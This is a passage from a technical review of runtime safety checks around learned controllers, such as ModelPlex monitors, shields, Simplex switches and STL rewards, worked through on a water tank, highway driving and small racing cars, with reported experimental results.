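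The tests confirm that 32-bit numbers are precise enough for this robot and that the monitors do not constantly raise false alarms. The results are less clear once the plant departs from the model. In simulations with hostile obstacles or large disturbances, the plant monitor raised its alarm and the fallback stopped the robot. Bohrer and colleagues write that this kept the robot safe, but the caption of their plot mentions a collision caused by the environment. The theorem guarantees nothing in these cases. None of the controllers was a neural network, though the proof would apply to one in the same way.

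### Trust in the other methods

A short independent program can check the finished shield table, so nobody has to rely on the synthesis program alone. For the 10-litre tank, it would check that each of the 28 permitted combinations of cell and flow keeps the water below the brim. The guarantee still depends on the abstraction, the code that assigns a measurement to a cell, and the translation of the written rule into an automaton all being correct.

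A hand-written monitor, such as Ishii's for Autoware, relies on its programmer wherever ModelPlex uses a proof. The risk of an unnoticed mistake is greater with STL because the formula is usually the only statement of the requirement, so no proof will fail if an engineer writes 4 seconds instead of the 2 that were needed.

In Simplex, the switch is often only a few lines of code, but its threshold comes from a calculation that may contain rounding errors or a wrong constant. Rechecking the safe region's inequalities in exact arithmetic can reduce this risk. Black-Box Simplex requires trust in the simulator that checks each plan, rather than in the baseline controller.

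## What should happen to a network output that fails the check?

A fixed fallback is one of several possible substitutes for a rejected action. Any safe action protects the tank, but only some let the network continue its task. If the network is still learning, the substitute also affects what it learns. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 works with hard safety guarantees and sorts their corrections into replacement, masking and projection. Simplex adds another option, handing over control for several cycles.

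### Four corrections on the tank

Suppose the level is 9 litres and the network proposes a flow of +1, when the limit is 0.5.

| Correction | What the tank receives | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a fixed fallback | 0 | One action known to be safe |
| Masking (the network's best allowed choice) | Whichever allowed flow the network scores highest | A test of every action on the list |
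| Projection (the nearest safe action) | +0.5 | A search of the safe set |
| Handover | −1 until the level falls to 4 | A baseline controller and a rule for switching back |

The replacement can also be a safe action chosen at random. Masking needs a network that scores several actions. Suppose the network gives the flows −1, 0, +0.5 and +1 probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%, and +1 is unsafe. The mask removes +1 and divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 40%, which gives 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%, so the most likely flow is now +0.5. Prebet and colleagues argue that it is not always reasonable to overwrite a network's whole output because its most likely action is unsafe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state, so masking only requires reading the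 best allowed entry from a table.

The four methods differ in how much of the response to a failed check they supply. A shield lists the allowed actions for every state, so it supports masking directly, and a shield placed after the network also chooses the replacement action. Simplex includes a baseline controller. A ModelPlex controller monitor only accepts or rejects an action, but a program can use it to test any candidate and can draw fallbacks from the verified envelope. An STL monitor supplies no correction, so the engineer has to design the response.

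### Lists and continuous ranges

If the network chooses from a list of actions, a program can test them one by one, in time proportional to the list's length. A fixed fallback takes the same time however many actions there are, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only practical choice when computing the safe set would take too long.

A network that outputs a continuous value has infinitely many alternatives, so the program has to search the safe set. For the tank the search is trivial, because the controller monitor's formula gives the safe flows as an interval. For larger systems, a common method uses a control barrier function, which works like the barrier certificate h in Simplex but also limits how fast h may fall inside the safe set. For the tank, if h = 10 − x and h may fall by at most half its value per second, the flow must satisfy f ≤ (10 − x)/2, the same limit as before.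 Finding h is the difficult part. Once h is known, and if the action enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the nearest safe action is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem with fast solvers.

The safe set may also have several pieces. A car that can pass an obstacle on either side has two separate ranges of safe steering angles, which no single interval can describe. Shao and co-workers' method avoids describing the set. It samples new actions around the rejected one, executes the closest one that passes the check, and uses a failsafe action if none does.

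Krasowski and colleagues also propose a form of masking for continuous outputs, which rescales the network's whole range to fit the safe range. At level 9 the safe flows run from −1 to +0.5. Their formula would turn +1 into +0.5, but it would also turn 0, which is already safe, into −0.25. To limit such distortions, they require the two ranges to have the same centre. For the tank, this leaves only −0.5 to +0.5 at level 9 and only 0 at level 10, so the network could never drain a full tank. They acknowledge that the method can be too cautious, and they know of no efficient general algorithm for safe sets that differ much from a box.

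Projection changes the network's action as little as possible, but it often chooses an action at the edge of the safe set. A flow of +0.5 at level 9 takes the tank to exactly 10 litres, after which only holding or draining is safe. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row left the network with very few safe actions, and small numerical errors sometimes made the optimisation problem unsolvable. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment may make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe set. A small error in the model can also do harm at the edge, as the leaking inlet showed. Fisac and co-workers therefore prefer the action that moves the system furthest from danger, and argue that it performs better than projection in uncertain real environments.

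### Justified Speculative Control

A correction relies on the same model as the check that triggered it. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combine masking with a test of the model itself. Their algorithm, Justified Speculative Control, works with any reinforcement learning method and repeats these steps in every cycle:

1. The model monitor checks the latest change of state.
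2. If the change passes, the controller monitor tests every available action, and the learner chooses among those that pass.
3. If the change fails, the learner chooses among all actions, including those the controller monitor would reject.
4. The plant carries out the action, and the learner updates itself from the result.

The model monitor passes in the first cycle because there is no earlier change to check. The algorithm assumes that at least one action always passes the controller monitor.

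Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model has a safety proof and the plant follows the model, every state the learner reaches is safe. This holds during and after training, however badly the learner chooses among the permitted actions.

The free choice in the third step has no such guarantee. Fulton and Platzer justify it on the grounds that the safety proof no longer applies once the plant departs from the model, so the controller monitor may block the one action that would help or allow a harmful one. Suppose the tank's inlet starts to leak 0.1 litres a second at level 6. The learner chooses +1, and the level reaches 8.2 instead of 8, so the model monitor fails. If the learner then chooses +1 again, the level reaches 10.4. The controller monitor would have capped the flow at 0.9, but with the leak the level would still have reached 10.2. The monitor's limit was wrong, but free choice made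 the overflow worse, and a fallback that drained the tank would have prevented it.

If the leak stops, the model monitor passes again and the learner returns to the verified actions. The theorem does not automatically apply again, because the tank's state may have left the invariant in the meantime.

Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on a simulated cruise control in which one car follows another. The following car could brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed, and Q-learning estimated values for a coarse grid of states. They tried the learned behaviour from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. In a second experiment, the simulator shifted the following car 2 units closer to the one ahead with a probability of 5%. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

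| Learner | Simulator | Crashes | Falls too far behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified Speculative Control | Matches the model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Matches the model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Justified Speculative Control | With random shifts | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | With random shifts | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitored learner avoided crashes but lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the ordinary learner, but by their own figures it fell behind more often. The safety condition only forbids collisions, so dropping back always satisfies it. The ordinary learner still crashed from four in five starting states, which suggests it had hardly learned the task and makes it a weak comparison. Neither learner used a neural network.

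While the model monitor is failing, a variant of the algorithm gives the learner the goal of returning to states that the model describes. With random shifts at a rate of 50%, the variant crashed from 34 starting states and the original from 41. At a rate of 5%, the variant crashed from 2 and the original from 3. These differences are small. On the leaking tank, the goal would give the learner no guidance, because the level departs from the model by 0.2 litres per full cycle whatever flow the learner chooses.

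### What the learner is told

When a shield turns a proposed flow of +1 into +0.5, the learner has proposed one action and the tank has received another. From the learner's point of view, every unsafe proposal now has the same effect as its replacement. The training record can describe the event in four ways:

- **The proposed action.** The learner records +1 together with the reward that +0.5 earned.
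- **The proposed action with a penalty.** The learner records +1 with the same reward minus a deduction.
- **The executed action.** The learner records +0.5 and its reward.
- **Both.** The learner receives the penalised record for +1 and the true record for +0.5.

The best choice depends partly on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), assume that the current network chose all the actions in the training data. The executed action breaks this assumption when it replaces the network's output. Off-policy algorithms, such as TD3, can learn from actions that the current network did not choose.

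Krasowski and colleagues compared the records and corrections on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each configuration, and gave all the corrections the same set of safe states. No corrected system ever violated the safety condition, whereas uncorrected PPO with continuous actions and uncorrected TD3 still had violation rates of 94% and 95% on the quadrotor after training.

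Averaged over the algorithms, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking, and the penalised record worked best. Learners with shields performed better at the start than those without, and improved about as fast or faster. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable barrier function or predictive controller already exists.

These results come from two small control tasks, and other comparisons are mixed. In an energy management study by Ceusters and co-workers, a failsafe replacement outperformed a random one. On a driving task, Brosowsky and co-workers found that learning was slightly faster with masking than with projection.

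### Whether the network comes to rely on the shield

A network trained with a shield may not learn to avoid mistakes, because the shield corrects them. One measure of this is how often the shield still has to step in after training. The table gives the share of steps in which random replacement changed the trained quadrotor controllers' actions.

| Training record | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, list of actions | TD3 |
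|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 23% | 2% | 12% |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Executed action | 86% | 82% | 7% |
| Both | 41% | 32% | 6% |

When PPO learned from the executed actions, it produced networks that relied on the shield in more than 80% of steps. TD3 did well with the same data, as expected of an off-policy algorithm. With projection and continuous actions, PPO needed correction in 44% of steps even with a penalty.

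The tank example suggests why a penalty usually helps. At level 9, projection turns proposals of +0.6 and +1 into the same flow, which earns the same reward, so the recorded rewards give the learner no reason to propose less. A penalty makes both proposals worse than +0.5. Wang proposes making the penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions, which would also make +1 worse than +0.6. Krasowski and colleagues caution that a penalty needs tuning and may fail if the learner finds an unintended way to collect reward.

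Removing the shield after training removes the guarantee, and it may also expose the network to states it never learned to handle. Qian and Mitsch (2023) note in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* that shielded training can harm safety in operation unless it also teaches the network to return to safe states. The Snake experiments described earlier showed such a loss of safety, while the retraining in Neural Simplex made the networks safer on their own. A low correction rate is a good sign, but the quadrotor figures come from only 30 test runs per configuration, far too few to justify removing the shield.

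*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares learners with and without a shield in a grid world where an opponent tries to catch the agent. The unshielded learner never learned to escape, and its reward stayed low. The shielded learner could learn its task because the shield handled the avoidance, so it would probably still need the shield in operation.

The shield may also need data that it prevents the learner from collecting. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds its model of the plant from the learner's experience. If the shield wrongly blocks an action, the learner collects no evidence that the action was harmless. The method therefore also has to explore actions that the shield would block, which makes training less safe.

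### Rewards computed from monitors

A yes-or-no check treats a flow of +0.6 at level 9 the same as a flow of +1. A graded reward gives the learner more information. One approach uses the robustness of an STL formula as the reward. For "always at most 10 litres", the reward is highest when the tank is empty, which encourages the learner to keep it empty. Any penalty for a bad flow also arrives a cycle late.

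Qian and Mitsch instead compute the reward from the ModelPlex controller monitor, which assesses the action before the plant moves. As in STL, "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger. Some of the monitor's conditions are equations, such as the requirement that the controller leave the measured level unchanged. A satisfied equation has a margin of exactly 0, which would hide the margins of the other conditions, so the calculation ignores equations that hold.

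For the tank at level 9, the remaining conditions have margins f + 1 and 0.5 − f:

| Proposed flow | Margin above −1 | Margin below 0.5 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| +0.6 | 1.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The negative values rank the two unsafe flows correctly, but the positive values are misleading. They are higher for draining slowly than for draining at full speed, only because −1 is the most the pipe can carry. Qian and Mitsch therefore add the monitor's value to the task reward only when the action fails the check.

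Like STL robustness, the monitor's value can mix different units, and a formula does not rank its conditions by importance. Qian and Mitsch use scaling functions that change the size of a value but never its sign. Cubing makes large violations count more but shrinks small ones (−0.5 becomes −0.125), so for speed limits they use the cube root when the violation is smaller than 1. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty by placing a task's requirements in a partial order. They report that earlier automated rewards had trouble guiding training effectively while satisfying several different requirements.

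Another option is to reward the change in the monitor's value from one step to the next. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final value minus the first. Such a reward can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, so it cannot correct a task reward that makes overflowing the tank worthwhile.

Qian and Mitsch tested these rewards on a simulated car that should drive as fast as the posted limits allow. They replaced a hand-written speeding penalty with the safety condition from a verified model of a train protection system. Training with the basic version converged after about 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for the hand-written reward, although the two used different learning rates. The resulting cars generally kept a larger distance from the speed limit and earned less of the original reward.

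Some of the trained controllers still broke the speed limit when a lower one lay ahead. In another test, Qian and Mitsch deliberately changed the monitor's settings so that the car had to meet each limit only by the end of its zone. When the reward gave extra weight to speed, the car aimed for 80 kilometres per hour at the end of the 80 zone and entered the 40 zone too fast. A mistake in the model would affect the learned behaviour in the same way. They recommend adding a shield based on dL, since a reward can discourage unsafe actions but cannot block them.

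## How have these checks performed around trained neural networks?

Qian and Mitsch recommend a dL-based shield for trained car controllers, and Prebet and colleagues have tested one in simulated highway driving. Their task came from a challenge set by the organisers of the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods, about a neural network that drives in a simulator called highway-env. Prebet and colleagues derived a ModelPlex monitor for this task and placed it around a trained network in two different ways. They also searched for inputs on which the network acts unsafely.

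### The condition for following another car

In the tested case, two cars share a straight lane and the network controls the one behind. The car ahead may accelerate or brake at any moment, within its physical limits. The rear car chooses an action at least once every T seconds. The network scores braking, keeping its speed and accelerating, and the car carries out the action with the highest score.

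The monitor accepts an action if the cars would not touch even in the worst case. In the worst case, the car ahead immediately brakes as hard as any car can, while the network's car carries out the action for a full cycle and then brakes with only its minimum guaranteed force.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, T is 1 second and the network's car can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared. If both cars brake at 5 metres per second squared, each needs 40 metres to stop. If the network's car keeps its speed, it covers 20 metres before it starts to brake, so the gap between the bumpers must be more than 20 metres. If it accelerates, it covers 22.5 metres in the first second and reaches 25 metres per second. It then needs another 62.5 metres to stop, or 85 in total, so the gap must be more than 45 metres. The last column of the table shows how the gaps grow if the network's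 car can be relied on to brake at only 4 metres per second squared.

| Proposed action | Gap needed with equal brakes | Gap needed with weaker brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | More than 0 m | More than 10 m |
| Keep speed | More than 20 m | More than 30 m |
| Accelerate | More than 45 m | More than 61 m |

The row for braking is the invariant. As long as the gap exceeds that value, braking is a safe fallback.

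### With and without the monitor

Prebet and colleagues used the same condition in an override and in a shield. The override replaces a rejected action with braking. It follows the VeriPhy approach but is written in ordinary Python, without VeriPhy's proofs about the compiled program. The shield, based on Justified Speculative Control, picks the action with the highest score among those the monitor accepts.

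Prebet and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs for each setting, all from starting states that satisfy the invariant. In ordinary traffic, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula developed to study congestion. In the hard-braking setting, the car ahead makes an emergency stop and the network's car has only its weakest braking force. The ordinary-traffic figures below come from their slides on the study.

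| Setting | Network alone | With override | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary traffic, reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Hard braking, crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard braking, reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The network looked flawless in ordinary traffic but crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car ahead braked hard. Each form of the check prevented every crash and tripled the reward. The monitor covers hard braking by design, so this result was expected from the proof. It also held in a simulator that differs from the model in several ways.

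In ordinary traffic, the override reduced the reward by about 5% and the shield did not reduce it, probably because they substitute different actions. At a gap of 30 metres in the example with equal brakes, the monitor rejects accelerating but accepts keeping the speed. The override brakes anyway, while the shield keeps the speed if the network scores that above braking. The recorded actions fit this explanation, since the shielded car kept its speed in 6.3% of time steps and the car with the override never did. In the hard-braking setting both earned the same reward, perhaps because an emergency stop ahead leaves little choice but to brake.

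### The unsafe inputs that testing missed

The network completed a thousand runs in ordinary traffic without a crash, which might have persuaded a team to use it without a check. Prebet and colleagues then ran a network verifier, a program that searches for every input on which the network breaks the monitor's condition. It found 14,917 regions of such inputs. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented.

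They blame the training. Cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn that they could. The simulator also always gave the network's car full braking power, contrary to the challenge's written specification, and seems to start its runs from only a small part of the permitted states.

They therefore trained a smaller network under harsher conditions. At least 80% of the starting states satisfied the invariant, and a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control cycle. To simplify the task, they assumed the network's car always brakes at full strength. This network had no crashes in 1,000 hard-braking runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions.

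| | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Two layers of 256 | Two layers of 16 |
| Cars in the verified situations | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Search time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from these regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, hard braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |

We can't tell from these counts which network is safer, because the searches covered different traffic situations and made different assumptions about the brakes. But the counts do show that 1,000 clean runs are weak evidence of safety. As with the valve that had not leaked in 1,000 control cycles, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, even for starting states like those in the test. The verifier also checks states that the simulator would rarely or never produce on its own.

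A network that chooses unsafe actions in some regions can still drive the car if a check blocks those actions. In the hard-braking setting, the large network with a check scored slightly higher (16.47) than the small network without one (16.08), although the two tests assumed different brakes.

### Where the simulator departs from the model

The proof assumes that the simulated cars behave like those in the dL model, but Prebet and colleagues found several places where they did not.

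The most basic mismatch was in what the commands do. In the specification, "brake" slows the car, but in the configuration used to train the supplied networks it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a simple controller then moves the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, braking lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. A monitor that accepts "brake" as always safe would be wrong in this case. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained their own networks with a configuration in which the three commands set the acceleration directly.

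The mismatch also affected the shield. Justified Speculative Control lifts its restrictions whenever the model monitor fails, which would have happened in most states because the simulator differed so much from the model. Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced the model monitor with a weaker test that only checks whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They also had to loosen the test's speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the maximum.

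The weaker test still checks the most important condition, that braking now would prevent a crash, but it doesn't check how the car reached its current state. If the brakes wore out, the full model monitor could detect that the car was slowing less than the model allows. The weaker test would accept every state until the gap was too small.

Another difference appeared when Prebet and colleagues let the car brake from the small network's unsafe regions. According to the dL proof, braking is enough to prevent a crash, yet the car crashed in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and in 40 cases with hard braking. The cause was the simulator's use of Euler approximation, which moves each car at a constant speed for a short time step and only then updates the speed. A braking car therefore travels slightly too far in every step.

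A simulation with steps of h seconds overestimates the stopping distance from speed v by v·h/2. If the network's car travels at 30 metres per second, the car ahead travels at 10, and both brake at 5 metres per second squared, their real stopping distances are 90 and 10 metres, so a gap of just over 80 metres is enough. With 10 steps per second, the simulated distances are 91.5 and 10.5 metres, so the simulated cars collide unless the gap is at least 81 metres. With 100 steps per second, the error in the gap shrinks to 0.1 metres.

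These crashes disappeared when Prebet and colleagues used smaller steps, but almost all the crashes that the network caused remained. The monitor could not have prevented the spurious crashes, because its fallback is also to brake. An engineer who tests a check near its limit would have to add a margin for the simulator's error or accept crashes that are irrelevant to the real car.

Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env in its current form is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. The written specification justified their decision to treat the model as correct and the simulator as wrong. They acknowledge that a project without such a specification would have to decide which of the two to change.

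### Real-time reachability on small racing cars

The highway study tested its checks only in simulation, on a straight road. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, applied a Simplex switch to a one-tenth-scale car, in simulation and on the physical vehicle. They extended the online reachability computation of Bak, Johnson and colleagues.

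The car drives at a constant speed and the advanced controller only steers. The experiments used three controllers: one that follows the centre line of the track, one that steers towards the widest gap, and a neural network that steers from camera images. The network was trained on recordings of a path-following controller on a track without obstacles.

In each 50-millisecond control cycle, the decision module computes where the car could go in the next second if the steering stayed as proposed. It represents the possible positions as small boxes. If a box touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted positions of another car, the module switches to the safety controller. The prediction assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction. The advanced controller regains control after its proposals have been safe for 30 cycles in a row, or 1.5 seconds.

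The safety controller is a slower version of the gap-following controller, limited to 0.3 metres per second. It stops when an obstacle comes within half a metre. Musau and colleagues did not verify this controller, so the system as a whole has no proof of safety. The module checks where the advanced controller's action leads, but not whether the safety controller could recover from there.

Each controller drove in 12 simulated settings, which combined three speeds, two numbers of cars, and tracks with and without obstacles. Every setting had five runs of one minute. Adding up the settings gives these totals:

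| Controller | Runs with a collision, without the switch | Runs with a collision, with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Centre-line controller | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap-following controller | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The switch helped the network considerably. All 12 remaining collisions happened in the settings with two cars, 7 of them at the highest speed of 1.5 metres per second. The gap-following controller did worse overall with the switch. At the lowest speed with two cars, it had no collisions on its own but collided in all ten runs with the switch. The safety controller drives more slowly than the other car, which travels at 0.5 metres per second, so the other car may have run into it.

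The safety checks also took away much of the network's control. The module judged 80% to 98% of the network's actions safe at 0.5 metres per second but only 19% to 38% at 1.5, so at the higher speed the network could rarely produce the 30 safe proposals it needed to regain control. Musau and colleagues eliminated all collisions in later experiments by looking much further ahead, but the safety controller then drove far more of the time.

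Uncertainty about the car has a similar effect, because the boxes grow when the module must allow for a range of possible engine characteristics. The table shows how much of the time the neural network stayed in control.

| Uncertainty in the model's parameters | Position known exactly | Position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

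Estimating the position hinders the network only slightly when the model is good, but when the model is poor, the errors in the model and the position estimate compound, and the network hardly drives at all.

The module has 25 milliseconds for each check. It starts with large boxes and, if time remains, repeats the computation with steps half as long, which makes the prediction more precise. On the car's own computer, a check took about 10 milliseconds on average and exceeded the limit in at most 0.03% of cycles. The longest check in a run averaged 32 milliseconds at 1 metre per second, which is still within the control cycle. On a laptop, checks took about 15 milliseconds on average, and 2.6% to 2.8% of them exceeded the limit. The car's computer appears faster partly because each computation stops as soon as it finds a possible collision, which happened often on the car's narrow track.

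### No direct comparison of the four methods

No published study appears to have run two or more of the four methods on the same task. The highway study comes closest, but its override and its shield use the same monitor, derived from a dL proof. It therefore compares two responses to a failed check and doesn't test whether a proof, an automaton or a recoverable region gives the best condition to check.

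Other teams have worked on the highway task, each with its own network or measure of success. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues override the networks supplied with the challenge. They use a published formula for the safe distance. In the example above it gives 45 metres, the same gap that the dL condition requires for accelerating. But their rule orders the car to slow down whenever the gap is smaller, whatever the network proposes. At 30 metres it makes the car brake, whereas the dL monitor would let the car keep its speed.

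Another of their rules speeds the car up when the gap is well above the safe distance, for example 70% above it. If both rules are active, the network in the example chooses the action only when the gap is between 45 and about 77 metres. A low crash rate for such a system would mostly be due to the rules. The rules' command to slow down may also have the fault that Prebet and colleagues found in the supplied configuration, where that command can speed the car up.

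Bombarda and colleagues also describe a more cautious rule that assumes the network's car is at top speed and the car ahead is standing still. With a top speed of 40 metres per second and the example's other numbers, this rule requires a gap of 245 metres. The simulator only reports cars up to 200 metres away, so the network's car would brake whenever it detected another car ahead.

*Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* also addresses the ABZ challenge, with a shield that runs a new search of a formal model in every cycle. The search is short because it covers only the time from the current traffic situation to the next check. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield for the same simulator that keeps a distance of 20 metres on roads with two or three lanes. *On the road again safely* (2025) uses temporal logic and statistics to measure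 trained agents' ability to cope with disturbances, but it does not intervene in their driving.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) compares several methods on one task. One tests actions in order of estimated value and executes the first that passes, much like the shield of Prebet and colleagues. Another only discourages unsafe behaviour during training. The paper compares ways of learning, and does not test a proof-derived monitor against an automata-based shield or a Simplex switch.

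These results come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The highway car had no crashes in 1,000 runs with ModelPlex checks, while the racing car still had 12 collisions in 60 runs with Simplex. But the highway car drove on a straight lane, where braking is a proved fallback, and the racing car had to avoid walls, obstacles and other cars with an unverified fallback. Computing a recoverable region for the highway car, with full braking as the baseline, would probably give a condition close to the dL monitor's, since both depend on the same stopping distances.

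A fair comparison would give every method the same network, starting states, assumptions about the brakes and computing time. It would also report how often each check intervened, to measure how permissive it is. The ABZ challenge could serve this purpose once "brake" means the same thing in its specification and its simulator.

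## Can the methods be combined, or replaced by a proof about the network?

The highway monitor likely matches a Simplex region, and such matches are not unusual. The four methods find safe states and actions in different ways, but an engineer can often derive a condition with one and check it with another.

| | Safe states | Test of a proposed action | Substitute action | Source of the condition |
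|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex | Invariant | Controller monitor | Any action in the envelope | A person finds it and a prover checks it |
| STL | Feasible set, if there is a model | A formula that includes the action | None | A person writes it |
| Shield | Winning region | List of allowed actions | Another allowed action | An algorithm solves a game |
| Simplex | Recoverable region | Forward switching condition | The baseline's action | Optimisation, reachability or simulation |

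### Translating one check into another

STL can express the tank's controller monitor, because a formula may include the proposed flow f. The full condition is an "always" formula:

G(−1 ≤ f and f ≤ (10 − x)/2)

No part of the formula refers to the future, so a program can compute its robustness before the valves move. The program should judge each action by the robustness at the current moment, because the minimum over the whole run stays negative after the first rejected proposal.

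An STL tool would monitor f ≤ 10 − x just as readily, although that limit suits a control cycle of 1 second, not 2. A person and a proof may supply the same formula for the monitor, but only the proof would have exposed this mistake.

A controller monitor with a proved fallback can also serve as a Simplex decision module. If the fallback preserves the invariant, and the monitor accepts an action only if the invariant will still hold at the next cycle, then the invariant is a recoverable region for the fallback, and a rejected action triggers the switch. The remaining difference is that Simplex usually keeps the fallback in control for several cycles.

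A shield's list of allowed actions likewise corresponds to the tests in a control envelope, except that a person usually has to find the envelope's invariant.

### Computing an envelope as a game

*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates this step for hybrid systems. The engineer supplies the possible actions, the differential equations and the safety condition. The program fills in the invariant and a guard for each action, the condition under which the controller may choose that action.

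Kabra and colleagues' main example is a train that must stop before position e. The train has position p and speed v, and in each cycle of at most T seconds it either accelerates at A or brakes at B. They treat this as a game in which the controller picks the action and the environment picks the length of the cycle. The best possible invariant contains every state from which the controller can keep the train safe forever. An action's guard is true when one cycle of that action is certain to end inside the invariant.

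A formula in the logic of such games describes this solution exactly, but it contains a loop, so a monitor could not evaluate it directly. CESAR therefore starts with a simpler game in which the controller picks one action and keeps it forever. If the train brakes forever, it stops in time when

e − p > v²/(2B)

This is the invariant. Accelerating for one cycle takes the train vT + AT²/2 further and raises its speed to v + AT, so the guard for accelerating is

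e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

With the numbers from the highway example (20 metres per second, a 1-second cycle, and 5 metres per second squared for both accelerating and braking), the train needs more than 40 metres to be in the invariant and more than 85 metres to accelerate, the same distances computed earlier for the network's car. The constants remain symbols, as in a hand-written dL proof.

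Sometimes a single action is not enough. In another example, a robot drives at constant speed V along a corridor of width 2R that turns a corner, and it can only go left or down. Going left forever ends at a wall, so CESAR at first counts only the downward stretch as safe. It then allows the controller one change of action, which adds the part before the corner, provided that the distance VT the robot covers in one cycle is less than the corridor's width 2R. Otherwise the robot may pass the turn between two decisions.

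CESAR can keep adding changes of action in this way. Every set it computes exactly is already a valid invariant, so it can stop early with a safe but smaller result. A shield's algorithm removes positions instead, so its intermediate sets may still contain some from which the controller loses. However, CESAR assumes that the fallback eventually settles on one action. It would miss the safe states of a car that must circle a race track at constant speed, because the car has to keep steering forever.

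Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems. Synthesis took between 14 and 49 seconds on a laptop, and KeYmaera X then proved every result correct in another 8 to 44 seconds. Six of the envelopes were as permissive as possible. The other two came from problems whose differential equations have no solution in real arithmetic, where CESAR has to approximate. Kabra and colleagues did the optimality tests by hand. For the train, they argue that no action is safer than braking, and they make this precise by comparing two copies of the train, one of which always brakes.

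If the tank's controller can choose only flows of −1, 0 and +1, the method gives x + ε ≤ m as the guard for +1 and doesn't restrict the other two. With a cycle of 2 seconds, the guard allows +1 up to and including level 8, whereas the shield with one-litre cells blocked it at exactly 8. Quantifier elimination still limits the size of the problems the method can handle.

### Shields for real-valued signals

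In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) build shields from STL formulas without a model of the plant. In their main example, a car engine's air-fuel ratio must stay within 20% of its target in power mode, and within 2% once it has settled back into normal mode.

An ordinary shield would turn each comparison into a true-or-false variable, so its output could require a deviation below 2% but not below 20%, which no number satisfies. Wu and colleagues prevent this by adding two automata to the safety game. One stops the shield from outputting combinations of values that no number fits. The other marks combinations that can never occur as inputs, so the shield need not handle them.

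When the shield has to correct a value, it first extrapolates from recent values and checks whether the extrapolated value is allowed. If not, a solver finds an allowed value close to the recent average, so that the signal doesn't jump. Across 13 sets of requirements, synthesis took at most 1.15 seconds. Corrections took less than half a millisecond, and checking an acceptable value took less than a microsecond.

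One of the tests uses the hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues. Comparing the new shield's 10 states with the 602 in the original safety game is misleading, because the STL formulas already contain the thresholds of 4 and 93 litres, which the original algorithm worked out from the tank's flows. The new shield has no model of the plant, so it can enforce these limits but could not have found them.

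The method is also useful only for signals that a program can set. Wu and colleagues note that the shield corrects the reported deviation, so that other components do not receive a bad value, but does not repair the engine. In the 10-litre tank, such a shield would change what the tank receives if it were applied to the network's proposed flow. If it were applied to the level, it would change only the reading and could not undo an overflow.

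### Proving requirements with deadlines

An STL monitor checks one recorded run, while a dL proof covers every run of a model but describes only the state in which a run ends. *A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems* (Ahmad and Jeannin, 2021) combines STL and dL in a logic for proving that every run meets timed requirements. In the paper's example, a car that starts to skid switches on its traction control, and its wheels must slow below a set rate at some point between 1 and 5 seconds later.

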